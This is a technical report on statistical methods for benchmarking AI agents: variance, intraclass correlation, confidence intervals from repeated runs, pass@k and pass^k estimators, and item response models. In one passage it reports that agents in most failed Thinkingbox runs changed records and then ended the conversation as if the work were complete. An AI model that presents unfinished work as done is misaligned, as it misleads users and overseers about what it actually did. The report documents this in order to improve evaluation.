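A single pass through a benchmark can give an excellent estimate of the fixed-benchmark score, but it doesn't show how precise the estimate is. Suppose agent A always solves half of all tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 50% chance on every task. If each agent runs once on 100 randomly chosen tasks, every pattern of successes and failures is equally likely for both, so no analysis of those results can distinguish the agents.

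| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Within-task variance, σ_w² | 0 | 0.25 |
| Between-task variance, σ_b² | 0.25 | 0 |
| ICC | 1 | 0 |
| Standard error, fixed-benchmark score | 0 | 5 points |
| Standard error, task-population score | 5 points | 5 points |

The last row is the same for both agents because, with one run per task, it depends only on the sum of the two variances. An evaluator can therefore calculate an interval for the task-population score from single runs. One method, the bootstrap, draws 100 tasks from the results at random with replacement, calculates their average score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of these averages, or about 40% to 60% if the agent solved 50 of the 100 tasks. In simulations with five runs per problem, Zhou and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true population score 93.5% to 94.8% of the time.

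With only one run per task, you can't estimate anything else in the table or work out how much reruns can help. When several agents attempt the same tasks once each, you also can't tell whether one agent did better on a particular task by luck or because it consistently does better on that task.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they divide a population into groups and sample one unit from each, as the US Current Population Survey does. Mosaferi (2019), in *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation*, explains that this gives an efficient, unbiased estimate of the average but no unbiased estimate of that estimate's variance. A common workaround is to merge groups in pairs and treat the two units as draws from one group. This overstates the variance, and the error grows with the difference between the groups' averages. The ordinary standard error formula,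 when applied to a fixed-benchmark score, goes further and treats all the tasks as one group.

Some surveys avoid the problem by sampling two units per group from fewer groups. In Mosaferi's simulations, this design raised the variance of the estimate by 10% when the number of groups fell from ten to five, but by only about 1% when it fell from 50 to 25.

### What a second run reveals

Two runs per task are enough to separate σ_w² from σ_b². *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that R runs per task can reveal only the first R moments of the success probabilities, which are the averages of p_i, p_i² and so on up to the Rth power. One run therefore gives only the average score, and a second adds the average of p_i², estimated by the share of tasks where both runs succeeded.

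It is simpler to count disagreements. If t randomly chosen tasks have two runs each and the results differ on d of them, then

σ_w² ≈ d/(2t) and ICC ≈ 1 − σ_w²/(m(1−m))

where m is the agent's average score. The relative error in σ_w² is roughly 1/√d. With 25 disagreements, the evaluator knows σ_w² to within about 20% and the standard error of the fixed-benchmark score to within about 10%.

Extra runs give a more precise estimate of σ_w² when they cover many tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on a fifth of the tasks and gets the same result every time on the rest, so that σ_w² is 0.05. Using 220 extra runs to repeat 220 tasks once each gives an estimate of σ_w² with a standard error of 0.010. Using them to repeat 55 tasks four times each gives a standard error of 0.014.

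Comparing results task by task also makes the variance estimate more stable. A common alternative is to run the whole benchmark several times and take the standard deviation of the total scores. Wang simulated 100 tasks with five runs each and a 50% success probability. The variance estimate based on total scores was about 500 times as variable as the one based on individual tasks.

Evaluators who have already rerun every failed task once can also estimate σ_w² by dividing the number of reruns that succeeded by the total number of tasks. This works because the chance that a task fails and then succeeds is p_i(1−p_i). If an agent fails 100 of 500 tasks and then solves 20 of them on the second try, σ_w² is about 0.04 and the ICC is about 0.75. The score should still come from the first pass, because including the reruns would bias it upward.

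### A guaranteed interval from 220 repeated tasks

In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) use the number of disagreements to compute a confidence interval with guaranteed coverage. Their main example has 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, 4,400 in total, and a budget of 1,100 runs. Before seeing any results, the evaluator randomly picks one of the five planned runs for each task, then a second for 220 randomly chosen tasks. The score is the average of the 880 task averages.

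The interval is for the average result of all 4,400 planned runs, most of which the evaluator never carries out. This average is close to the fixed-benchmark score, differing by about a third of a percentage point if σ_w² is 0.05.

The calculation has three steps. In this report's notation, there are n tasks and R planned runs per task. Of the n tasks, t are run twice, and d of those give different results on their two runs.

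1. **Bound the number of disagreements.** Chance may have produced unusually few disagreements, so the evaluator replaces d with an upper bound, U, on its expected value. For a 95% interval, U is the largest u for which u − d + d log(d/u) ≤ log(40), where log is the natural logarithm. With no disagreements, U is 3.7.

2. **Convert it to a variance.** The variance of a single run is proportional to the chance that two runs disagree. The variance of the score is therefore at most V = (R−1)U/(2Rnt), or 1/(4n) if that is smaller.

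3. **Calculate the half-width.** The interval extends b + √(2Vx + b²) on either side of the score, where x = log(80) and b = (R−1)x/(3Rn).

The table applies these steps to the example.

| Disagreements in 220 pairs | Upper bound U | Interval, either side of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 1.0 points |
| 11 | 22.6 | 2.2 points |
| 22 | 37.3 | 2.7 points |
| 44 | 64.6 | 3.6 points |

Without any repeats, the interval would extend 4.6 points either side, even if the estimated score happened to be exactly right.

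The guarantee makes the interval fairly wide. With 22 disagreements, σ_w² is about 0.05, and the usual normal approximation gives an interval for the fixed-benchmark score that extends only 1.4 points either side. But intervals from this approximation can be slightly too narrow. When Zhou and colleagues simulated them on 99 problems with five runs each, nominal 95% intervals contained the fixed-benchmark score 91.3% to 94.5% of the time.

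### How fast the interval can shrink

Cheng and colleagues prove that some of the interval's width is unavoidable with one run per task. For any method with guaranteed 95% coverage, there is a case in which all five planned runs of each task agree and the estimated score is exactly right, but the interval's average width is still at least about 0.29/√n when the number of tasks, n, is large. With 880 tasks, that is about one percentage point.

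The proof compares two kinds of results that look the same after one run per task. In the first, an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. In the second, exactly two of the five planned runs succeed on every task, so the true score is 40%. If 42% of the single runs succeed, the true score could be 42% in the first case but must be 40% in the second, so the interval has to allow for both.

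Repeating t tasks removes much of this uncertainty. If the evaluator has to cover every task, the smallest achievable width is proportional to

1/√(n(t+1))

Doubling the number of tasks halves the interval's width if the evaluator always repeats the same fraction of tasks, but narrows it by only 29% if each task is run once.

If the evaluator may skip tasks, the smallest achievable width is proportional to

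1/√(n(t+√n))

With no extra budget, they would skip about √n of the n tasks, or 29 of the 880, and use the saved runs to repeat others. The width would then fall in proportion to n^(−3/4).

No method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor, even if it uses early results to choose later runs. But both rates apply only when all planned runs of each task give the same result. Otherwise the interval is wider, though it still contains the average of the planned runs at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the results aren't independent, because the runs are chosen at random.

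### Replaying LiveCodeBench

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They used 16 model configurations, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took the first five results for each of 880 tasks. They then simulated 1,000 evaluations per configuration at each budget. In this test, their interval bounds the error in the score and the number of disagreements together, not in separate steps.

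They compared their method with uniform sampling, which draws the same number of runs at random from all 4,400. With a budget of 1,100 runs, uniform sampling leaves about 209 tasks with no runs. The table shows the median ratios of their method's interval width and mean squared error to those of uniform sampling.

| Repeated tasks | Total runs | Width ratio | Error ratio | Configurations with a narrower interval |
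|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | 1.562 | 0.113 | 0 of 16 |
| 8 | 888 | 1.105 | 0.112 | 3 of 16 |
| 15 | 895 | 0.966 | 0.115 | 9 of 16 |
| 88 | 968 | 0.807 | 0.120 | 14 of 16 |
| 220 | 1,100 | 0.694 | 0.130 | 15 of 16 |
| 440 | 1,320 | 0.673 | 0.126 | 14 of 16 |
| 880 | 1,760 | 0.677 | 0.110 | 14 of 16 |

Running every task once cut the mean squared error by 89%, but the interval was 56% wider. With 220 tasks repeated, the interval was 30.6% narrower, and it would have been more than twice as wide if the calculation had left out the disagreements. Repeating more than 220 tasks added little advantage over uniform sampling.

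At 1,100 runs, only DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview had a wider interval than with uniform sampling, by 4.9%, although its mean squared error was 68.5% lower. The error ratios imply an ICC of about 0.72 for this model, the lowest of the 16 configurations, compared with about 0.88 for a typical one. The interval was probably wider because more of the model's repeated runs disagreed, so the method could not rule out large errors.

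The intervals were also wider than they needed to be. They contained the true average in at least 99.2% of simulations at every budget, while the target was 95%.

### When the method gains nothing

A handful of repeats is not enough, as the table shows. Skipping tasks didn't help either. At the four smallest budgets, the version that skipped 29 tasks gave wider intervals than uniform sampling in all 16 configurations, by a median of 29% to 35%. The researchers had emphasised this version in the plan they wrote before looking at the results.

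The method can also do worse than uniform sampling on small benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues constructed results in which every task's runs agreed, which is the best case for their method, and repeated about 10% of the tasks. The interval was 34% narrower than with uniform sampling when there were 512 tasks, but 31% wider when there were 128, and many agent benchmarks have fewer than 128 tasks.

The method also did poorly on agents. The researchers replayed the SWE-bench Verified runs recorded by Bjarnason and colleagues, grouping them into sequences of up to two attempts that ended at the first success or the first failure. The method's interval was narrower than uniform sampling's in only 6 of 144 comparisons. With sequences of up to 1,000 model responses, it was narrower in 27 of 528, and the median interval was 51% wider.

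These tests measured the outcome of a whole sequence, so they don't directly show how the method would perform on an agent's single-run success rate. The method would probably still gain little, because the same agents' estimated ICC was only about 0.5 in the R2E-Gym scaffold, well below that of DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, though it was higher in nano-agent. For most agent evaluations, repeating some tasks is therefore useful mainly for estimating σ_w², which the evaluator can use in an ordinary approximate interval.

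### How well a small pilot works

Zhou and colleagues tested how accurately a pilot can estimate the ICC. They split their 99 LeetCode problems at random into groups of 50 and 49, estimated the ICC from two or three runs on the group of 50, and compared the estimate with the ICC for the other group. They repeated this 200 times for each of 14 models. The average error was 0.10 to 0.11 with two runs and 0.09 to 0.11 with three, depending on which runs they used for the comparison. The error was still 0.08 when they used all five runs on both groups, so most of the error came from having few problems.

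An error of 0.1 in the ICC rarely changes the decision. If the true ICC is 0.74, a pilot might give an estimate of 0.64 or 0.84. Unlimited reruns would then appear to narrow the interval for the task-population score by 20% or 8%, when the correct figure is 14%. In all three cases, doubling the number of tasks would narrow it more.

A small pilot also needs a correction if the evaluator estimates the ICC as Mustahsan and colleagues did, since their method gives values that are too high when there are few runs. With two runs per task, an evaluator can correct such an estimate, ICC₂, with

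ICC = (3 × ICC₂ − 1)/(1 + ICC₂)

For GPT-5 on GAIA's easiest level, the correction lowers the two-run estimate from 0.797 to 0.774, the same as the published estimate from 64 runs. The corrected value is within about 0.01 of the 64-run estimate in five of the six combinations of model and level. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest level, where the correction gives 0.20 instead of 0.30. That level has only 26 questions, and GPT-4o scored 6.6% on them. The correction removes the bias but not the random error, which can be large when there are few tasks or few successes.

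### From the first pass to a decision

These results suggest a simple procedure for an evaluator with a published benchmark:

1. Before starting, choose a random subset of tasks to repeat. It should be large enough to produce about 25 disagreements, which usually means 100 to 250 tasks. On a smaller benchmark, repeat every task.
2. Run every task once and the chosen subset a second time.
3. Average the runs on each task, then average across tasks to get the score.
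4. Use the disagreements to estimate σ_w² and the ICC, and calculate a separate interval for each score of interest.
5. Decide whether more reruns are worth their cost.

Suppose an agent scores 60% on 500 tasks, and 24 of the 200 tasks that are run a second time give a different result. Then σ_w² is 24/400 = 0.06, σ_b² is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, and the ICC is 0.75. With these 700 runs, the standard error is 1.0 point for the fixed-benchmark score and 2.1 points for the task-population score.

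More reruns may be worthwhile if the evaluator wants to detect small changes between versions on the same tasks. Bringing every task up to five runs would take another 1,800 runs and halve the standard error of the fixed-benchmark score to 0.5 points, but it would lower the standard error of the task-population score only from 2.1 to 2.0 points. By Miller's quick test, reruns stop helping the task-population score once σ_w²/R is much smaller than σ_b². With two runs per task, these values are 0.03 and 0.18, so an evaluator interested in the task-population score should spend the money on new tasks if any are available.

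Any further reruns should cover the whole benchmark or a new random subset, because rerunning only the tasks whose results differed between runs would bias a simple average of all the results. The guarantee from Cheng and colleagues also applies only if the evaluator chooses the repeats, including how many to do, before the first result.

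## Measures that count several attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Every formula so far concerns an agent's average success rate in a single run, but some claims are about several runs of the same task. A developer who lets an agent try five times and keeps any working solution needs to know how often at least one run succeeds. A company that will give the agent the same job every day needs to know how often all of the runs succeed.

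The developer needs pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds. The company needs pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. For a task with success probability p_i, pass@k is 1 − (1−p_i)^k and pass^k is p_i^k. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Neither pass@k nor pass^k can be calculated from the average success rate alone. If Devstral-2 in the nano-agent scaffold had its average success probability, 0.635, on every SWE-bench Verified task, it would solve 99% of tasks at least once in five runs and 10% of them in all five. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 76.2% and 49.1%, which are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

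### Estimating both measures from repeated runs

Suppose c of the R runs on a task succeed. The standard estimates for that task are

pass@k: 1 − C(R−c, k)/C(R, k)

pass^k: C(c, k)/C(R, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@k formula in 2021 for models that write code. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k and its formula in 2024, together with tau-bench. The evaluator applies the formula to each task and then averages over tasks.

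The formulas count groups of k runs. If three of five runs succeed and k is 2, the five runs form ten possible pairs. Three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. Nine pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. Both estimates are unbiased because each pair consists of two separate runs.

A common shortcut for pass^k is to raise the observed success rate to the power k. In the example, this gives 0.6² = 0.36 instead of 0.3. The shortcut is too high on average because it is equivalent to drawing runs with replacement, which can count the same success more than once. The bias is exactly p_i(1−p_i)/R for k = 2 and can be much larger for higher k. If p_i is 0.5 and the evaluator has five runs, the true pass^5 is 3.1%, but the shortcut gives 11% on average. The corresponding shortcut for pass@k is too low.

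Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact run-to-run variance of the unbiased pass^k estimate for one task:

Var = Σ [C(k, s) × C(R−k, k−s)/C(R, k)] × (p_i^(2k−s) − p_i^(2k)), summed over s = 1 to k

The part in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k runs share s runs. Groups that share runs tend to have the same outcome, so more overlap increases the variance. Replacing p_i with 1 − p_i gives the variance for pass@k.

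In practice, the evaluator has to use c/R in place of p_i, so the estimated variance is zero whenever all the runs have the same result, even if that happened by chance.

To get the standard error of the fixed-benchmark score, the evaluator adds up the variances of the n task estimates, divides by n² and takes the square root. For the task-population score, the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the n task estimates by √n. Bowyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they did not know how best to build a conventional confidence interval for pass@k, and suggested a Bayesian model instead. The standard errors above give an approximate interval, but on small benchmarks it is no more reliable than the normal approximation that Bowyer and colleagues criticised.

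### Why R has to be at least k

A task with fewer than k runs has no groups of k runs to count, and no other formula can make up for the missing runs. With R runs per task, an evaluator can estimate only the averages of p_i, p_i² and so on up to the Rth power, but both measures depend on higher powers when k is larger than R.

Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator runs every task twice, and consider two possible populations of tasks.

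| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the tasks | p_i = 0 | p_i = 1 |
| The other tasks | p_i = 2/3 | p_i = 1/3 |
| Share with two successes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share with one success | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share with no success | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| pass@10 | 75% | 99% |
| pass^10 | 1% | 25% |

With two runs per task, the two populations produce the same results on average, so even a million tasks would not distinguish them. Adding a third run to each task would reveal the difference, because all three runs fail on 28% of tasks in population A and 22% in population B.

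Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that R runs per task generally leave a range of possible values for pass@k when k is larger than R. The exceptions are results that are compatible with only one distribution of p_i. They conclude that tasks and runs are not substitutes here. More tasks make the estimates more precise, while more runs per task increase the largest k that an evaluator can estimate without further assumptions.

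### Dividing 800 runs

The rule for an average success rate was to run as many tasks as possible once each. For pass^4, the evaluator needs at least four runs per task, and more than four may be better. With a budget of 800 runs, the evaluator could run 200 tasks four times each or 100 tasks eight times each.

If the tasks are a random sample, the variance of the estimated pass^4 is (V_b + V_w)/n. Here V_b is the variance of p_i^4 between tasks, and V_w is the run-to-run variance of one task's estimate, averaged over tasks.

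Suppose first that the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of p_i^j is then 1/(j+1), so pass^4 is 1/5 and V_b is 1/9 − 1/25 = 0.0711. With four runs, a task's estimate is 1 if all four succeed and 0 otherwise, so V_w is the average of p_i^4 − p_i^8, which is 1/5 − 1/9 = 0.0889.

With eight runs, there are 70 groups of four. Two randomly chosen groups share one run with probability 16/70, two runs with probability 36/70, three with probability 16/70 and all four with probability 1/70. Putting these probabilities into Milletarì and Kundu's formula and averaging over p_i gives V_w = 0.0335.

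If p_i is 0.5 on every task, V_b is zero, and V_w is 1/16 − 1/256 = 0.0586 with four runs and 0.0140 with eight.

| | p_i spread evenly | p_i = 0.5 on every task |
|---|---|---|
| V_b | 0.0711 | 0 |
| V_w with four runs | 0.0889 | 0.0586 |
| V_w with eight runs | 0.0335 | 0.0140 |
| Variance, 200 tasks run four times | 0.00080 | 0.00029 |
| Variance, 100 tasks run eight times | 0.00105 | 0.00014 |

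When the p_i are spread evenly, 200 tasks give a lower standard error than 100 (0.028 against 0.032). When every task has a p_i of 0.5, 100 tasks give about half the variance of 200. Both examples are symmetric around 0.5, so the results for pass@4 are the same.

Adding runs per task can reduce variance more than adding tasks because the evaluator can group the same runs in many ways. For an average success rate, doubling the runs on a task halves its run-to-run variance, which only makes up for having half as many tasks. For pass^4, eight runs provide 70 overlapping groups of four instead of two separate ones. V_w therefore falls by a factor of 4.2 when every p_i is 0.5, and by 2.7 when the p_i are spread evenly. But in the second case, differences between tasks cause much of the variance, and halving the number of tasks adds more variance than the extra groups remove.

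For agents, the design with more tasks will usually be better. If the p_i follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.5, eight runs on 100 tasks beat four runs on 200 only when the intraclass correlation (ICC) is below about 0.17. The threshold changes with the mean, but most of the agents and models in the earlier sections have ICCs well above it. So an evaluator with plenty of cheap tasks will normally do better to run each one k times and spend the rest of the budget on new tasks.

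On a fixed benchmark, V_b does not contribute to the variance, and runs beyond the kth reduce the variance unusually quickly. Going from four runs per task to eight reduces the variance of the pass^4 score by a factor of 2.7 to 4.2 in these examples, compared with a factor of 2 for an average success rate. This advantage shrinks with more runs. With every p_i at 0.5, going from eight runs to 16 reduces the variance by another factor of 2.7, and the reduction from each later doubling approaches a factor of 2.

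### How conclusions change with k

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each task ten times, which gives 252 possible groups of five runs per task. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold scored 34.4% on a single run and 52.9% on pass@5, which requires at least one of five runs to succeed. On pass^5, which requires all five to succeed, it scored 15.5%, less than half its single-run score.

Devstral-2 in the same scaffold had almost the same single-run score, 35.4% at temperature 0, but its pass@5 was about 60%. Two agents with nearly equal single-run scores can therefore differ by seven points on pass@5. Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one. As k grows, pass@k keeps rising and pass^k keeps falling unless every task's result is certain, so neither is a limit on what the agent can do.

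The differences are even larger on Thinkingbox-bench, which was introduced in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) to test agents on business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. The agent talks to a simulated user and uses tools that can change a company's records. A run succeeds only if the final records are exactly right, with no missing or extra changes. In 30 of the 507 tasks, the agent's final reply must also meet certain requirements. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each task. The simulated user is a language model whose wording varies, so some of the variation between runs comes from the user.

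The table shows five of the models. The last column is the share of tasks that a model completed in all 20 runs, which is the unbiased estimate of pass^20.

| Model | One run | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

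GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score about the same on a single run. Kimi-K3 can complete nearly all the tasks given enough attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never completed 147 of them but was far more consistent on the rest. The published standard errors imply an ICC of about 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.47 for Kimi-K3. GPT-5.4 scores seven points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a single run and 20 points higher on pass@20, but 20 points lower on pass^20.

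For most models, Li and colleagues report higher pass^20 figures than the table does because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. They chose this shortcut because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. However, the shortcut has a large upward bias. At a success probability of 0.9, the true pass^20 is 12%, but the shortcut gives 26% on average. Kimi-K3's published figure is 17.6%, compared with 13.4% in the table. The published figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, corresponds to exactly 241 of the 507 tasks, so it appears to come from the unbiased formula. This apparent mix of methods makes the published column unreliable for comparing models.

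Repeated runs also help show what training has changed. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing similar tasks outside the benchmark. Its single-run score rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions task by task and found that the observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90.

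The trained model's lead in pass@k shrank as k increased. It was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. The trained model's estimated pass^5 and pass^20 were higher than the original's. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve and didn't greatly extend the range of tasks it could solve. A nonsignificant difference doesn't rule out a small gain in range, but the pattern fits how Li and colleagues chose the training tasks. They left out tasks that the original model probably solved less than 8% of the time, so the model had little chance to learn the hardest ones.

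An evaluator who looked only at single-run scores would have seen a nine-point improvement without knowing which kind it was. A developer who already lets the model try 20 times and can recognise a correct result would gain almost nothing from the trained version.

### Predicting pass@k for large k

Sometimes k is far larger than the number of runs the budget allows. A model with hundreds of millions of users may receive the same harmful request thousands of times, and its developer may want to know how likely it is that at least one attempt will get past the safeguards. To estimate pass@1,000 from 20 runs per task, the developer has to assume something about how success probabilities are distributed.

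Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume a beta distribution. They find the two parameters, α and β, under which the observed numbers of successes are most likely. The predicted pass@k is then

1 − [β/(α+β)] × [(β+1)/(α+β+1)] × … × [(β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)]

When α and β are both 1, the p_i are spread evenly and the formula gives k/(k+1).

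They tested the method on recorded results from mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 runs for each of roughly 100 to 200 problems. Using a small part of the data, they predicted pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 and compared the predictions with the full data. Their method was more accurate than the usual approach, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k and sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. It was also more accurate than an earlier way of fitting a beta distribution, which predicted values that were too low for large k.

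Kazdan and colleagues also change which problems get the most runs. For a simple estimator of pass@k, they show that the best number of runs on a problem is proportional to

√(p_i(1−p_i)^(2k−1))

For k = 1, this is Neyman allocation, which favours tasks with p_i near one half. For larger k, the allocation is largest at p_i = 1/(2k), so an evaluator interested in pass@100 should concentrate on tasks that the model solves about once in 200 runs. Since the p_i are unknown, their procedure gives each new run to the task with the fewest successes, and breaks ties in favour of the task with the fewest runs. In simulations, the procedure helped most when a few very hard tasks were mixed with many easy ones. On the real data, they could not clearly separate its benefit from that of the beta model.

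Tasks with no observed success largely determine the prediction. If p_i is 0.01, ten runs will all fail 90% of the time, but 100 runs will include at least one success 63% of the time. If p_i is zero, all 100 runs will fail. Ten failures in a row barely distinguish the two cases. Singh and Singh describe the troublesome range as p_i between about 1/k and 1/R, which is too low to reliably produce a success in R runs but high enough to affect the result over k runs.

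Without a model, an evaluator can often say very little about such tasks. Singh and Singh give a simple bound based on the share of tasks with no success in R runs. If a confidence interval for that share runs from a to b, the share that would still have no success after k runs is between a^(k/R) and b. Suppose an agent fails all ten runs on 60 of 200 tasks. The 95% interval for the share is about 24% to 37%, so pass@100 could be anywhere from 63% to almost 100%. The full counts of successes can narrow this range, but may not narrow it enough.

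Singh and Singh used some of the same 10,000-run records to measure how much uncertainty remains. They assumed an unlimited number of tasks with 16 runs each and calculated the range of failure rates at k = 1,000 compatible with the results. On MATH problems, the highest compatible rate was 183 times the lowest for one Llama model and 2,612 times the lowest for another. These ratios compare failure rates, so pass@1,000 itself may change little where failures are rare.

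Even with 10,000 runs, the model never solved 87 of the 140 programming problems from CodeContests, so the estimate of pass@1,000 still depends on what is assumed about those 87. If they are impossible for the model, pass@1,000 is 28.7%. A standard adjustment that allows for small, nonzero success probabilities raises it to 32.2%.

A beta distribution removes the ambiguity by assuming a smooth shape, but the prediction can be badly wrong if the real distribution has a different shape. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 runs and every other problem in more than 20% of runs. The beta forecast understated the remaining failure rate at k = 1,000 by a factor of at least 85, because a smooth curve fitted to the easy problems gave almost no probability to one that hard. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction need not approach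 the true value even with unlimited data. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the fit is sensitive when a model passes or fails most problems every time, as in their LeetCode results. Dewasurendra (2026), cited by Milletarì and Kundu, also studies the limits of forecasting pass@k beyond the observed number of runs.

Bayesian methods make the assumption explicit by starting from a prior distribution for p_i, but the prior can dominate the forecast. If an agent fails a task ten times out of ten, a prior that spreads p_i evenly between 0 and 1 gives a 90% chance of at least one success in 100 new runs. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 70%. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues estimate the prior from all the tasks together, so results on other tasks inform the forecast for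 a task with few successes. This makes the choice of prior less arbitrary, though its shape near zero is still an assumption.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend ranking models by their estimated success probability, with a Bayesian interval, instead of by pass@k. Evaluators add runs until the intervals are narrow enough, and treat two models as different only if their intervals don't overlap. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, this gave stable rankings with fewer runs than pass@k did. This works well for finding out which model is better on a typical attempt. It can't replace pass@k when the question is about retries, because the model with the higher success probability may have the lower pass@k, as the Thinkingbox results show.

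### Which measure suits which claim

Pass@k is the right measure for a claim that an agent can do something if it gets several attempts. Examples include a dangerous capability that an attacker needs to use only once and a proof that a computer can check. Pass@k suits a commercial product only if someone can recognise the successful run and the failed runs do no harm.

Business tasks often meet neither condition. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs and found that in 81% of them the agent changed the records at least once and then ended the conversation as if the work were complete. A user would have had no obvious reason to try again. The benchmark restores the original records before each run, but a real second attempt would start with the records as the first one left them. An agent that learns from its failed attempts also needs a separate test, because pass@k assumes that every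 attempt starts afresh with the same chance of success.

The single-run success rate describes what a user can expect from one attempt. An evaluator can estimate it with one run per task, while pass@k and pass^k require several when k is greater than 1.

**Dependable performance.** Pass^k is the right measure for a claim that an agent will do the same task correctly every time, with k set to the number of times the task will recur. A high pass^k doesn't mean that the agent will handle k different requests in a row without a mistake. Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 runs, but with an average success rate of 66.5%, its chance of completing 20 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark would be about 0.665^20, or 0.03%.

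## How run-to-run variation enters item response models

Evaluators can't fairly compare two agents' average success rates if one agent attempted harder tasks. Item response models deal with this by giving each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and predicting the probability of success from the two. The models come from educational testing, where they let examiners give people different questions and still place everyone on one scale (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Item Response Theory*). An evaluator who knows the difficulties of a benchmark's tasks can estimate a new agent's ability from a few well-chosen tasks, but still has to decide whether to use the next run on a new task or on one the agent has already attempted.

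The simplest version is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960:

q_i = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b_i)))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b_i is the difficulty of task i, and q_i is the predicted probability of success. This probability is 50% when the agent's ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The two-parameter model multiplies the gap θ − b_i by the task's discrimination, a_i, which determines how steeply the probability rises with ability. If the agent's ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, the probability is 62% when a_i is 0.5 and 88% when a_i is 2.

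### What a probability of 73% means

Holland (1990) contrasts two interpretations of the probability in these models. Under the "stochastic subject" interpretation, 73% means that this particular agent would succeed in about 73 of 100 reruns. Under the "random sampling" interpretation, it means that about 73% of all agents with the same ability succeed on the task, though any one of them might succeed every time or never.

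Test theorists have long left the choice open. Birnbaum's chapter *Some Latent Trait Models*, which set out the two-parameter model in the 1960s, allows the probability to refer either to persons or to persons and replications together. According to Chen and colleagues, Rasch adopted the stochastic-subject view, but the random-sampling view is probably more widely accepted now.

For exams, the distinction is hard to test because people remember questions they have already seen. Older test theorists had to define a person's true score as the average over imaginary repetitions with no memory of earlier ones. An evaluator can give an agent the same task in a new session that retains nothing from the last one. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that this makes nearly independent repetitions much easier to arrange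 for language models than for people, though independence is not automatic.

Reruns can test the stochastic-subject interpretation. Suppose 100 agents of equal ability attempt a task and 73 succeed. If each agent has a 73% chance on every run, as this interpretation holds, then about 73% of the agents that failed should succeed on a second attempt, the same share as among those that succeeded. If each agent always gets the same result, none of the agents that failed will succeed on a second attempt. Real agents fall between these extremes.

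### Why one run per task can't separate interaction from luck

An agent's actual success probability on a task, p_i, can differ from the probability predicted by the item response model, q_i. For example, the agent's language model may have seen the solution in training, or the scaffold may lack a tool that the task requires. A difference between p_i and q_i that persists across runs is an agent-by-task interaction. The remaining variation, of individual run outcomes around p_i, is run noise.

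With one run per agent and task, an evaluator can't tell how much of the variation comes from each source. The table shows three groups of agents with the same ability attempting a task with q_i = 0.5.

| Success probabilities in the group | Succeed in a single run | Get the same result in two runs |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Half at 0.25, half at 0.75 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 50% | 100% |

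The single-run results are the same on average in all three groups, so a second run is needed to tell the groups apart. Adding agents or tasks wouldn't help, because a single run succeeds with probability q_i however widely the p_i are spread around q_i.

Single runs can still reveal an interaction that covers many tasks. If several agents do better than predicted on every JavaScript task, an evaluator can see the pattern and give each agent a separate ability for JavaScript. An interaction between one agent and one task leaves no pattern across tasks, so single runs can't reveal it this way.

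### Three ways to use repeated runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in S of R runs on a task. Evaluators have used these results in an item response model in three ways.

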